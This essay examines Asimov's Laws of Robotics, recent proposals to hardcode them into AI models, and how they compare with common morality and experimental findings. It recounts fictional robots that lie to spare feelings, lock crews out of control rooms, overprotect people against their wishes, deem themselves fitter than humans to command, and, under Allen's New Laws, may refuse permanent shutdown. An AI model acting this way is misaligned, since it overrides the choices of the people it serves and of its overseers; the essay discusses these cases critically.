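# Asimov's Laws of Robotics: Do They Match Common Sense, and Can They Govern Real Robots?

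## What the Laws say and what it would take to make them precise

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) made up for the robots in his stories. He first printed all three together in 1942, and people have quoted them ever since, well outside science fiction, when the talk turns to how machines ought to treat human beings. Slightly compressed, they run:

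1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The First Law bans robots from injuring people and, in its inaction clause, imposes a duty to rescue them. A robot can satisfy the ban by standing still, but it may well violate the inaction clause by doing so. Asimov traced the clause to "The Latest Decalogue", a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough that mocks people who refrain from killing but see no need to keep anyone alive.

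In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep "rescuing" workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots that lack the inaction clause. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a study that treats the stories as trials of an engineering design, explains how such a robot could harm someone despite the ban on injuring people. It could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight in time. Letting go would injure nobody, but once the weight was falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it.

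The "unless" clauses shape a robot's behavior as much as the duties do. Because the First Law overrides obedience, nobody can use a robot as an accomplice in battery, murder or suicide, and a robot must stop even a programmed task if continuing would hurt someone. Self-preservation comes last, so a person can apparently order a robot to dismantle itself, and it must comply unless the loss would harm a human. A robot also may not injure an attacker to save itself, and Clarke points out that it would need a good deal of speed and dexterity to defend itself within that limit.

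### Where the Laws came from

Asimov was tired of a stock plot in which robots turn on their makers. In a 1976 conversation published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), he said he rejected it because he assumed that people able to build robots would also know enough to build in safeguards. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot, like any other machine, should be "engineered to meet certain safety standards".

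The wording of the Laws came out of a conversation on 23 December 1940 between Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Each credited the other. The blog post *Robots and Asimov's Three Laws* (2009) relays the account in Asimov's memoir, in which Campbell made up the Laws on the spot, counting them off on his fingers. Campbell said he had only summed up principles already present in Asimov's robot stories. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, the First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in March 1942. If Campbell was right, the Laws began as a description of how some fictional robots already behaved and only later became rules for how robots should behave.

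In "Runaround", which Asimov (1950) collected in *I, Robot*, an engineer on Mercury recites the Laws, counting them off on his fingers much as Campbell had done. He calls them the rules "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain", Asimov's imaginary computer. "Positronic potentials" settle any conflict between the Laws. Danger creates a potential that pushes the robot back, an order creates one that pushes it forward, and the robot moves in the direction of the stronger. Later stories make the Laws part of the mathematics on which the whole brain depends, and treat the English sentences as a rough translation for laypeople. Robots in these stories are forced by their circuits to follow the Laws, so they don't consult them and then decide whether to comply.

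Asimov's stories assume that someone has already turned "harm" and "human being" into quantities that a circuit can compare. He never shows the equations, so a real engineer has only the English wording of the Laws. Asimov had no reason to supply the mathematics, since, in a remark Clarke quotes, he said there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to provide the conflicts he needed for new stories.

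### The Zeroth Law

Asimov came to think that the Laws had a gap. Read strictly, the First Law requires a robot to protect the person in front of it even if humanity as a whole perishes as a result. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), he imagined huge immobile machines that manage the world's economy and slightly harm a few individuals for the general good. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), he turned this idea into the Zeroth Law, which repeats the First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being". The Zeroth Law outranks the other three, so the First Law now has an exception, like the Second and Third.

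Characters in the novel challenge the Zeroth Law almost at once. A human roboticist asks the robot that formulated it whether it can point to humanity, as anyone can point to a person and see whether that person is hurt. The robot later suggests that a mind might detect the hum of all human thought together, but real robots are not telepathic and could not use this test. One of the robots complains that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties" and the Zeroth Law with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke finds this contrast slightly overstated, since harm to individuals is a matter of probabilities too, but he agrees that the estimates get far harder for groups. Giskard, the first robot to act on the Zeroth Law, ruins its own brain because it cannot be sure that it chose rightly. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986) another robot, Daneel, who has lived by the rule for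 thousands of years, concedes that in practice robots could never decide what injures humanity.

Asimov had his own characters report that a rule with an undefined term was unusable. "Human being" and "harm" may be no better defined.

### The proposal to hardcode them

People still propose to use the Laws on real machines. *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026), an April talk at Princeton University's Keller Center, took "First Law Robotics" as its theme, while granting that the Laws had served mainly as a literary device. The technology investor Tyler Winklevoss made a blunter proposal on 15 September 2026, during a public argument over whether artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. He posted that Asimov had asked and answered the safety questions in the 1940s. He wrote that the companies building the most capable AI systems "can hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their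 models today", and asked what they were waiting for.

Novak (2026) replied in Gizmodo the next day with *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI Apocalypse*. Novak imagined an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, that is ordered not to injure anyone and then breaks into Bank of America and takes billions of dollars. If "injure" means only physical harm, the agent has done nothing wrong, at least until the theft leads to hunger and homelessness. If the word also covers financial loss, it could rule out ordinary commerce, which often leaves somebody poorer, so Novak wondered whether an AI could take part in commerce at all.

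Novak also objected that the present worry concerns software agents, not humanoid robots. That seems the weaker point, since a lawmaker could write "AI system" where Asimov wrote "robot". The bank example would still apply after that change. A third complaint was that giving a model the Laws resembles telling a chatbot to make no mistakes. This problem is separate from vagueness, because a machine might break even a perfect rule.

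In Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (24 September 2026), Kristen French argued that no universal definition of injury or harm exists, and that a robot may struggle to weigh harms to different people or even to recognise a human in an ambiguous case. She called the Zeroth Law a "doomsday clause" because it would let robots excuse local atrocities in the name of the greater good. She also noted that some chatbots already have a small number of hard rules for high-risk subjects. Winklevoss's idea that companies can give a model fixed rules is therefore plausible, but it is doubtful whether Asimov's Laws are suitable for that purpose.

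A recital in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) held that the Laws must address the designers, producers and operators of robots, since they "cannot be converted into machine code", but it gave no argument for this claim. The legal paper *Law-Following AI* describes the approach such statements assume, in which somebody translates a legal text into formal code line by line. The paper considers this approach outdated because current AI systems can already reason about laws written in ordinary language. Somebody who wants to "hardcode" the Laws might therefore write them as mathematics, or might give the English sentences to a language model, a program trained on text that can read and apply them. With a language model, the wording stays vague and the model has to interpret it each time.

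### Specifications, constraints and utilities

Four ideas from engineering and decision theory make the problem easier to state. Suppose a robot carries soup to care home residents.

A *specification* states what a machine must and must not do, precisely enough for someone to check the machine's behaviour against it. "Never exceed half a metre per second within two metres of a person" is a specification because an inspector could check it with a tape measure and a stopwatch. "Be careful near people" is too vague to check in this way.

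*Formalising* a rule means restating it in logic or mathematics so that a program can compute whether an action satisfies it. The speed rule is easy to formalise because the program only has to compare the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person with two fixed numbers. "Do not injure a human being" is harder because a programmer must first decide which measurable quantities represent injury. Impact force is an obvious candidate, but it would miss injuries such as scalds, as well as the harm done by an insult.

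A *hard constraint* is a condition that no plan may violate, whatever its benefits. If "never hit a resident" is a hard constraint, the robot discards every plan that breaks it, however much hot soup the plan would deliver, and then compares the rest.

*Expected utility* works by trading gains against losses. The designer gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it is, the robot multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, and it adds up the results. Say that a quick delivery is worth 10 points, a slow one 6, and a collision minus 500. (The numbers are invented.) The quick route carries a 1% chance of a collision and the slow route 0.1%:

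- Quick route: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9
- Slow route: 0.999 × 6 + 0.001 × (−500) ≈ 5.5

The robot goes slowly. If the designer had scored a collision at minus 300, the totals would be 6.9 and about 5.7, and the robot would hurry. The corridor is the same in both cases, so the robot's choice depends on how bad the designer thinks a collision is.

The First Law reads like a hard constraint, but the soup example shows that treating it as one can leave the robot with no permissible option. If the robot may not adopt any plan with a chance of collision, it can't take either route and must stay in the kitchen. But then the resident misses lunch, and if that counts as harm, the inaction clause forbids staying in the kitchen too. Asimov's robots avoid this problem because they can judge how much risk is tolerable, an ability that the text of the Laws doesn't mention.

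### Three tests

To serve as the specification of a working robot, the Laws would have to pass three tests. Every term must correspond to something the robot can sense or compute. The rules must determine what the robot should do in every situation it will meet, and people must find those decisions acceptable.

Other terms besides "harm" need precise definitions. A robot has to tell a human being from another robot or a mannequin. It also has to recognise an order and, as Clarke observes, distinguish it from a casual request. A resident who says "I'd love a cup of tea" may be making a request rather than giving an order. "Through inaction" needs a definition too, because at any moment there are many things a robot is not doing, and some of them would have helped someone.

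A set of rules can define its terms precisely and still not cover every case. Two people may be in equal danger when the robot can reach only one of them. Two residents may give opposite orders, and the Second Law does not rank one person's order above another's. In "Runaround" a robot circles a pool of selenium indefinitely because an order and its self-protection exactly balance. The robot also has to decide in time for its decision to be useful. Clarke describes a robot that could act at once to protect someone, or could pause to gather more data and perhaps find that another person is in worse danger. If it keeps gathering data, it has in effect chosen to do nothing. He also notes that an attacker might neutralise a robot guard by ordering it to wait, because Asimov seems never to have settled whether the Laws still operate in a waiting robot.

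The Laws also produce some clear verdicts that hardly anyone would want. One of Asimov's robots, which can read minds, concludes that disappointment is an injury and tells people whatever they hope to hear. Another can hold an energy beam steadier than the human crew can, so it shuts them out of the control room for safety's sake. A robot that takes the ban on injury literally might also hold back the victim of an assault to keep the attacker from getting hurt. Each of these robots is working properly and acting on a reading of the First Law that the wording permits.

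A repair that helps the Laws on one test can easily hurt them on another. If "harm" means an impact above a certain force, the robot can measure it, but the definition allows the bank robbery. If "harm" means whatever a sensible person would object to, the verdicts improve, but the robot then needs a sensible person's judgement, which the programmer still has to specify. Letting the robot pick at random whenever the rules tie is an easy way to improve coverage, but the family of the person it didn't pick may object.

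Asimov would probably have worried least about whether people would accept the Laws. He held that the Laws only state what everyone already expects of both people and tools.

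## Checking the Laws against ordinary morality

Asimov gave two arguments that the Laws are common sense. The first is that a robot that obeys the Laws behaves like a good person. The second is that the Laws require of a robot only what people already expect of a hammer or a toaster. The first argument is a claim about *common morality*, the moral judgements that most people share and act on without a theory, so anyone who shares those judgements can check it.

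The argument comes from the story "Evidence" (1946). Stephen Byerley, a district attorney, is running for mayor, and a rival politician accuses him of being a robot in human form. Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, explains how one might prove it. Somebody could cut Byerley open or X-ray him, or somebody could watch how he behaves, since a robot has to keep the Laws. If he breaks one, he is human. If he keeps them all, that proves nothing, because good people keep them too. Asimov has her go through the Laws from last to first:

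- Third Law: every human being is supposed to have an instinct of self-preservation.
- Second Law: a good person with a social conscience defers to proper authority, such as a doctor, a boss or the government, and follows laws and customs even at some cost in comfort or safety.
- First Law: a good person loves others as himself, protects them, and risks his life to save another.

If Byerley keeps all three, Calvin concludes, he may be a robot and "may simply be a very good man".

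For her purpose, Calvin only needs to show that good people do what the Laws require. An engineer needs the converse, that a machine that follows the Laws will act as a good person would. This doesn't follow, just as the fact that good people pay their taxes doesn't mean that everyone who pays taxes is good. Calvin also improves the Laws when she restates them. The Second Law requires obedience to "human beings", which she changes to "proper authority", and she equates the First Law with loving others as oneself, which requires much more than keeping them from harm.

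The story's ending doesn't help Calvin's case much either. Byerley sets up a scene by spreading the rumour that he can't hit a man. When a heckler dares him to, he knocks the heckler down in front of an enormous audience. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and he wins the election, though she later hints that the heckler was a second robot. The voters are fictional, but Asimov expected his readers to believe in them, and they evidently didn't think that a good man would keep the First Law to the letter.

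Asimov made the tool argument in his own voice, in a guest commentary for a home-computing magazine, Compute!'s *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981). He wrote that he deserved no praise for the Laws, because they were "obvious from the start" and applied as a matter of course to every tool that people use. Each Law has a counterpart:

- A tool must be safe to use.
- A tool must do its job well, unless doing so would harm the user.
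- A tool must stay in one piece, unless its job or somebody's safety requires it to break.

Plenty of household equipment fits this pattern. A ground-fault circuit interrupter cuts power to a drill when current leaks and might be flowing through the person holding it. A fuse melts to prevent a house fire. *A Question of Responsibility* quotes Asimov's description of his robots as "machines designed by engineers" and then describes the Laws as three engineering safeguards, a view that makes them the safety standard for a very advanced appliance.

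### Harming people and failing to help them

Most people think it is worse to push a stranger into a canal than to walk past one who has fallen in. They blame the passer-by too, at least if a lifebelt was within reach, but they don't call him a murderer. If the rescue would have meant diving into freezing water, many wouldn't blame him at all. The First Law forbids both injuring people and failing to rescue them, ranks the two equally, and sets no limit on how much may be risked or given up for a rescue.

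Clough's lines, "Thou shalt not kill; but needst not strive / Officiously to keep alive", work as satire because readers agree that merely not killing people is a poor standard. It doesn't follow that failing to save someone is as bad as killing them, or that the duty to save has no limit. The word "officiously" suggests that someone can try too hard to keep another person alive. Doctors sometimes quote the couplet in earnest, as advice against prolonging a dying patient's life by every possible means.

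The robots in "Little Lost Robot", which drag technicians out of weak radiation, are officious in this sense. When the staff say that a person can safely stay in the field for half an hour, the robots reply that a technician might forget the time and stay for an hour. They ignore even strict orders to keep away. In stronger fields the radiation destroys a robot's brain before it reaches anyone, so the base loses an expensive machine without making anyone safer. There have been two accidents since the work began, neither fatal.

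A human colleague who behaved like this would soon be fired. The technicians know about the risk, the risk is small, and they have chosen to take it for the sake of their work. All of this matters in common morality, but the inaction clause makes no allowance for it. One could define "harm" to exclude small, chosen risks, but then the definition would have to determine when a robot should intervene, which the Law was supposed to do.

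The base's remedy of deleting the clause goes too far the other way, because it allows a robot to drop a weight over someone's head and then decline to catch it. Ordinary people would say that anyone who did this had killed the person, even though gravity did the last part. They hold that someone who creates a danger has a much stronger duty to remove it than a bystander has. Neither version of the First Law makes this distinction, since the full one holds both to the same strict duty and the shortened one excuses both.

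Later in the story Calvin tries to find the altered robot among 62 normal ones. A weight falls towards a man in a chair, and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The normal robots leap forward every time, even on the tenth trial, when they must know that the man is safe. Then the experimenters run cables between the robots and the man. The robots believe the cables would electrocute them, and all 63 stay in their seats. One robot had suggested to the others that a robot that died on the way would save nobody, and might be missing when someone else needed it later. Most people would accept that excuse. They would also excuse a person who refused to die for a stranger even when the rescue would work, but the robots never consider this. One of them asks how much its own destruction matters compared with a human being's safety, and takes the answer to be obvious.

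In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids protect people without limit. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, they won't let the hero's wife cook because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. They also forbid her to drive in the country, because drivers have accidents, or to read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in danger. If people find this frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the urge to rebel, and even the memory of having rebelled.

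Troynovant traces the humanoids' conduct to the same basic rules as Asimov's, which is nearly right. Williamson's machines follow a single directive, to serve and obey and to guard people from harm, with no separate ban on injuring anyone. Asimov's ban might stop the surgery, if an operation that leaves the patient healthy and contented counts as an injury. But his robots would still stop people from cooking with knives, because the First Law overrides an order such as "Let me use the knife." In a care home, a robot on the same principle would take away a resident's whisky and cigarettes and then, very likely, her walks in the garden. Most people think an adult in her right mind may decide these things for herself.

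The clause also lets people control a robot by putting themselves in danger. The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* retells "Runaround", in which the robot's keepers break its endless circling by exposing themselves to harm, so that the First Law overrides everything else. They mean well, but a blackmailer could do the same. Clarke imagines a man who threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts somebody else. Most people would try to stop the suicide but refuse the demand, and they would not think the threat made the violence more acceptable. A robot under the First Law would face harm to a human being whichever way it chose, and the Law's wording does not distinguish between the two harms.

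Self-defence raises a similar difficulty, because the First Law does not distinguish between attacker and victim. In "Evidence", Calvin's colleague Alfred Lanning doubts that a robot could work as a prosecutor, since prosecutors send people to their deaths and the Laws make no exception for the guilty. A robot, he says, may not harm a human being, "variety skunk, or variety angel". Calvin asks him what a robot would do if a madman were about to set fire to a house full of people. She thinks it would try hard to stop him without killing him, but would kill him if it had to. It would then need psychotherapy, because it would have broken the First Law to obey it "in a higher sense".

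That is close to what people would expect of a decent human rescuer, including the distress afterwards. But Calvin reaches this conclusion by comparing the number of people in the house with the one man outside it. If the house had only one occupant, most people would still let a rescuer use force against the arsonist because he is the one making the threat, but the Law would give a robot no reason to prefer the occupant.

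The inaction clause also weakens Calvin's defence of Byerley's job. She says he only establishes the facts, while the judge passes sentence, the jailer locks the prisoner up and the executioner kills him. People accept this division of responsibility, and don't call a truthful witness a killer, because they distinguish between doing harm and letting it happen. The inaction clause removes that distinction, so a robot that could see where the trial was heading would have to try to stop the execution.

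### Whose orders, and which ones

Apart from "his fellow man", each of the proper authorities Calvin lists has authority over only some matters. A doctor can tell you to take pills but not how to vote. A boss can set your hours, but only until you leave the job. The Second Law, by contrast, gives every human authority over every robot on every subject, unless obeying would harm a human.

Asimov saw this problem, and Clarke quotes one of his characters asking whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or an intelligent person who doesn't know enough to foresee what the order will do. In the same story, the robots settle on a sensible-sounding answer, that they should obey a human being who is fit to give the order by "mind, character, and knowledge". They then reason that the shape of a body has nothing to do with fitness, and one robot concludes that its fellow robot is more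 fit than any of the humans. The robots' idea of authority was an ordinary one, but it went wrong because they also judged who had that authority.

The Second Law lets a robot refuse an order only to prevent harm, but good people also refuse for other reasons. They won't forge a signature, read a neighbour's letters or break a promise just because someone tells them to, even if they expect no harm from it. A robot following the Law has to do all three unless it counts the result as harm. Restricting who may give orders wouldn't fix this, because a legitimate boss can ask for a forged signature. To build a robot that refuses such orders, an engineer would at least need a list of what to refuse besides harm, which the Laws don't provide.

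### Dying on command

Calvin's argument for the Third Law is the weakest of her three. She appeals to an instinct for self-preservation, which is different from a duty. People disagree about whether throwing one's life away is wrong or only terribly sad.

They agree much more about the place of self-preservation below obedience. If a stranger orders you to jump off a bridge, you may refuse. The nearest human parallel to the robot is the soldier, a comparison the roboticist David Bourne made in the University of Memphis' *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a web page of replies to a researcher's email about the Laws. A private is supposed to go to his death if an officer commands it. Bourne pointed out that this arrangement assumes the officer knows more about the situation, makes exceptions for field commanders who know more than headquarters, and allows a military tribunal to decide afterwards who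 was right. The Second and Third Laws impose the private's duty on robots without any of these conditions.

Bourne also thinks that the Third Law is "not a very good one" for machines. People make many mistakes when they program computers and robots, so it is reasonable for a machine to check before it damages itself. A computer asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. Most robots refuse commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows, and Bourne thinks they should. If he is right, it is doubtful that the Second Law should outrank the Third, even for robots that are nothing like people, such as ordinary industrial arms.

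The novelist Roger MacBride Allen, who wrote a 1990s trilogy set in Asimov's fictional universe, changed the Laws wherever they differ from common morality. According to ETHW's *Asimov's Ethics of Robot Behavior*, he removed the inaction clause, replaced obedience with cooperation, and freed the Third Law from the Second, so that nobody can order a robot to destroy itself. These "New Law" robots would fit in better among human colleagues, but they would also be free to let someone drown, and buyers might object to a robot that could refuse to be shut down permanently.

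### What a fuller list of moral rules contains

The American philosopher Bernard Gert spent much of his career trying to write down the rules of common morality, and he arrived at ten. The table lists them beside the Laws.

| Gert's rules | What the Laws provide |
|---|---|
| Do not kill, cause pain or disable | The First Law covers these. |
| Do not deprive of freedom or pleasure | The First Law covers these only if "harm" includes them. If it doesn't, the inaction clause may require a robot to break them. |
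| Do not deceive, keep your promises, do not cheat | No Law covers these. An order can require a robot to break all three. |
| Obey the law | A robot must obey people, whether or not what they ask is legal. |
| Do your duty (the duties of your job or role) | A robot has such duties only if someone orders it to perform them. |

Gert's list has no general rule requiring people to prevent harm. He treats preventing harm as an ideal, which people deserve praise for pursuing but can't pursue all the time, as they can refrain from killing. He also doesn't require people to obey just anyone. He lets people break any rule for a good enough reason, provided they could accept everyone knowing that anyone may make the same exception. So the humanoids, who take away people's freedom to keep them from burning their fingers, would have to explain why everyone should be free to do the same to everyone else.

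The British philosopher W. D. Ross drew up a shorter list in 1930. He thought that people have duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs they have done, repay kindness, distribute goods fairly, help others, improve themselves and avoid injuring anyone. He generally gave the duty not to injure more weight than the duty to help, a distinction the First Law doesn't make. Obedience isn't on his list. He based the duty to obey a country's laws on gratitude, implied promises and the good the laws do, so the duty doesn't hold when none of those reasons apply.

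Each of Ross's duties is *prima facie*, meaning that it binds a person unless a stronger duty conflicts with it in that case. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov’s “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, prefers this approach to any theory built on one absolute duty, because it captures the conflicts that people face and leaves room to add or amend duties. She admits that its main defect is the lack of a procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, but thinks that a machine might learn one by generalising from ethicists' answers in particular cases. Asimov's fixed ranking is a procedure that a programmer can use, but it gives the same answer whether obeying an order would lead to a death or a grazed knee.

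### Whether an intelligent robot should be under the Laws at all

So far the robot has been the one that might do wrong. The British AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks that the Laws may wrong the robot. In his reply on the University of Memphis page he calls them "pretty silly", because "they just express a form of racialism or speciesism". Suppose that a robot is as intelligent as you are, has been around as long, and has as many friends and dependents. Then, he argues, it should be under exactly the ethical rules that you are under. He would regard building the Laws into some robots as unethical, so for him the question of whether anyone can implement them comes second. (He also thinks that their vagueness is the main obstacle to doing so.)

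Sloman's objection applies only to robots of that kind. If robots are not humanlike, he says, their designers have the same responsibilities as the designers of nuclear power plants or giant dams. He adds that more intelligent machines would be less likely to share the human taste for religious intolerance, greed and cruelty, since they would have better goals to pursue. He gives no argument for this, but his case against discrimination doesn't depend on it, because human beings have equal standing without first proving that they are harmless.

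Anderson reaches a similar verdict from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew, a household robot, has a gift for carving wood. He wins the right to keep his earnings, and then a judge grants him his freedom, though he still follows the Laws. On his way to the library, he meets bullies who order him to undress and take himself apart. He must obey, and he can't defend himself without risking injury to them. A human friend arrives in time to save him. Andrew eventually arranges for his brain to decay like a human's, and the world accepts him as a man as he dies, two hundred years after he was made.

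Her argument covers two possibilities. The first is that a robot has *moral standing*, meaning that others must consider its interests when deciding what is right. Philosophers' proposed tests for this include the capacity to suffer, self-awareness, and the ability to want the right in question. Andrew passes most of them, so it is wrong to force him to live as a slave. Anderson concedes that moral standing would be very hard to establish in a real robot, because a sceptic could always say that someone had programmed it to talk that way.

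If robots have no moral standing, Anderson still thinks the Laws are unsatisfactory, for a reason she takes from Immanuel Kant. He held that animals have no standing of their own but that people should not mistreat them, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Anderson argues that the Laws leave a robot helpless against bullies, who get into the habit of cruelty and later make people suffer. In the story, the gang that torments Andrew goes on to jeer at the man who rescues him. Anderson gives this worry more weight the more a robot resembles a person.

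The part about Andrew is persuasive if anyone ever builds a robot like him. The part that relies on Kant is weaker. It assumes that abusing robots makes people crueller to one another, which a scene in a short story can't establish. It is also mainly an argument about how people should behave, while the Laws are rules for robots. Anderson grants in a note to the later journal version, *Asimov’s “three laws of robotics” and machine metaethics* (2007), that the Laws strictly place no permissions or obligations on humans, though she finds it natural to read them as licensing a permissive attitude. Legislators could deal with the bullies by making it an offence to abuse robots, or engineers could let robots ignore orders to damage themselves. Either change would leave the ban on injuring people in place.

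Anderson also holds that Asimov used "The Bicentennial Man" to reject the Laws as a basis for machine ethics. *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) repeats this claim. It is hard to reconcile with the Compute! commentary, in which Asimov still wrote, five years after the story, that the Laws were the only way rational human beings could deal with robots, "or with anything else". Perhaps he thought that the Laws suited nearly all robots and that Andrew was an exception.

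### Tools or good people

An obvious reply to Sloman and Anderson is that the Laws are meant for tools, and tools can't be discriminated against. The position paper *Robots Should Be Slaves* makes this reply. It argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, not as companions of equal rank, and it counts a digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot. Taken as advice to manufacturers, this avoids the problem of Andrew because they would not make a robot like him. As its title indicates, *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) rejects the premise.

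However, if a robot is a tool, Calvin's comparison with a very good man no longer justifies the Laws, because no one thinks that good people are at the disposal of whoever wants to use them. Asimov could answer that "tool" describes what the robot is and "good person" describes how it acts, so a robot might be a tool that acts like a good person. That is consistent, and it would cause no trouble in most everyday work, where a good nurse and a good machine would do the same things, such as serving soup without scalding anyone.

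A good person and a good tool would sometimes do different things. A good person would refuse an order to forge a signature, but a good pen would still write it. A person also has every right to refuse an order to destroy themselves, whereas a tool should require at most the kind of safety check that Bourne describes before it is dismantled. Only the comparison with tools therefore supports the Second Law's requirement to obey anyone and the Third Law's low rank.

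The inaction clause is harder to defend, because neither argument supports it as Asimov wrote it. Good people have only a limited duty to rescue, and tools have none. A smoke alarm is meant to save lives, but we don't expect that of a kettle. The tool argument also supports only a narrower ban on injury, since "safe to use" refers to the user's safety, and a rifle can be very safe for the person holding it while endangering others.

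The arguments can be combined in one way that supports the clause. People's duty to rescue has limits largely because the rescuer stands to lose something, such as an afternoon, a limb or a life. If a robot is a tool with no interests of its own, it has nothing to lose, and it is not obvious why it should stop where a tired person may. This is probably the best case for asking more of robots than of people, and it explains why a robot that sacrifices itself for a child seems admirable rather than exploited.

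It removes only one of the limits, though. In "Little Lost Robot", the rescues burdened the technicians, who couldn't get on with their work, and the owners, who kept losing robots. In Williamson's story, they burdened the people whom the humanoids rescued. A robot with no interests of its own would still have to respect the interests of the people it rescues, so a defensible inaction clause would need an exception for risks that people have knowingly chosen. How far robots should go beyond what people owe each other depends partly on what the public wants from robots, and psychologists have begun to ask people about this.

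## What experiments show people want from robots

Psychologists usually study this question with *vignettes*, short invented stories in which a robot has to choose what to do. Participants read a story and rate the robot's choice, typically on a seven-point scale. Researchers often include stories with a human in the robot's place to see whether people hold machines to a different standard.

One small study, *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021), did this for each of Asimov's Laws. It gave 40 students in Poland three stories about robots and the same three about people. In the first, a gang of boys tries to steal medicine that a carer is bringing home to an elderly man, and the carer hits one boy and pushes another. In the second, the head of a hospital orders a surgeon to stop in the middle of a heart operation and hand over to a slower, less experienced human,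 and the surgeon obeys. In the third, a soldier gives up searching for a lost backpack of missile parts because enemy sentries are guarding the spot. The table shows the students' average approval, from 0 to 5.

| What the robot or person did | Law concerned | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the boys | First (broken) | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Left the operation when told to | Second (kept) | 3.55 | 3.25 |
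| Gave up the search | Third (kept) | 3.18 | 3.83 |

The robot that broke a Law got more approval than the two that followed one. Most students defended it by saying it was protecting itself and the old man, but the First Law has no exception for this. Wasielewska concludes that people find the Laws "moderately right", but that average combines fairly strong support for obedience with a clear rejection of the ban on injuring people.

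Wasielewska deliberately left out the ranking of the Laws, but including it changes how two of the stories should be interpreted. A robot that abandons its mission to save itself puts the Third Law above the Second. A surgeon who leaves a patient to a worse surgeon may have broken the First Law's inaction clause, and some students said they approved only because they assumed nobody's life was at risk. The study therefore can't show whether people accept Asimov's ranking. No one seems to have asked people directly how they would rank the three Laws.

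Films have also made the Laws famous, which may partly explain why people approve of them. But only 20% of the 2,500 respondents to *Asimov's Laws* (2021), a quiz on the polling site Tellwut, said they knew any of Asimov's work. The respondents were volunteers collecting points towards gift cards, so the figure is rough.

### Causing harm and allowing it

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested the First Law's two halves against each other, though it wasn't designed to study Asimov. In its scenario, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The robot breaks the First Law either way, because diverting the train kills a man and doing nothing lets four die.

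Across two online experiments with a total of 316 people, participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train. They blamed the human more for diverting it than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot about equally for either choice. Common morality treats killing as worse than letting die, but the First Law doesn't. Participants came close to dropping that distinction when they judged the robot, which is the best experimental support for the inaction clause.

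However, participants found the robot's intervention more permissible than the human's only if they had read about the human first. But Takanori Komatsu and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in Japan, where people judged a robot more harshly than a human for doing nothing. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments and suggests that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. On that account, a robot that does nothing gets little credit for having meant no harm.

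Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no such double standard. Their participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that respected it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. The results may conflict because the studies used different stories, and a runaway train is a more extreme case than most. People seem to blame a robot for standing by about as much as they would blame a person, and possibly more.

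### Whose safety comes first

The First Law protects "a human being" but has no rule for choosing between people. This is a practical problem for driverless cars, because a car might have to endanger its passenger to spare people in the road. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016) asked nearly 2,000 Americans about such cases in online surveys. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers, and they disliked the idea of a government requiring cars that would sacrifice them.

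The researchers called this a social dilemma. As citizens, participants wanted cars designed to protect everyone, but as customers they wanted one that was "safe to use" in the narrow sense of Asimov's argument about tools. In an interview recounted in *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, Rahwan argued that even someone who cares only about saving lives should take such preferences seriously, because if driverless cars could save thousands of people, more people will die if public distrust delays them.

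The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on in 2018, showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked them to choose which of two groups it would kill. Visitors made 39.61 million decisions in 233 countries and territories, according to Wasielewska. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They cared very little whether the car had to swerve or could carry on, which again fits a Law that treats action and inaction alike. The Law doesn't account for the preference for the young, because it gives a robot no reason to save a child before a pensioner.

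The Moral Machine's large sample was not representative, because visitors chose to take part and many were young men. The game also told them exactly who would die, which no real car knows, and made them pick a victim. In a 2020 study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat the two groups equally, and people overwhelmingly chose it, ignoring age, sex and social status. So the Moral Machine probably measured how people break a tie when forced to. When they can choose equal treatment, they seem to want something close to Asimov's First Law, which refers only to "a human being".

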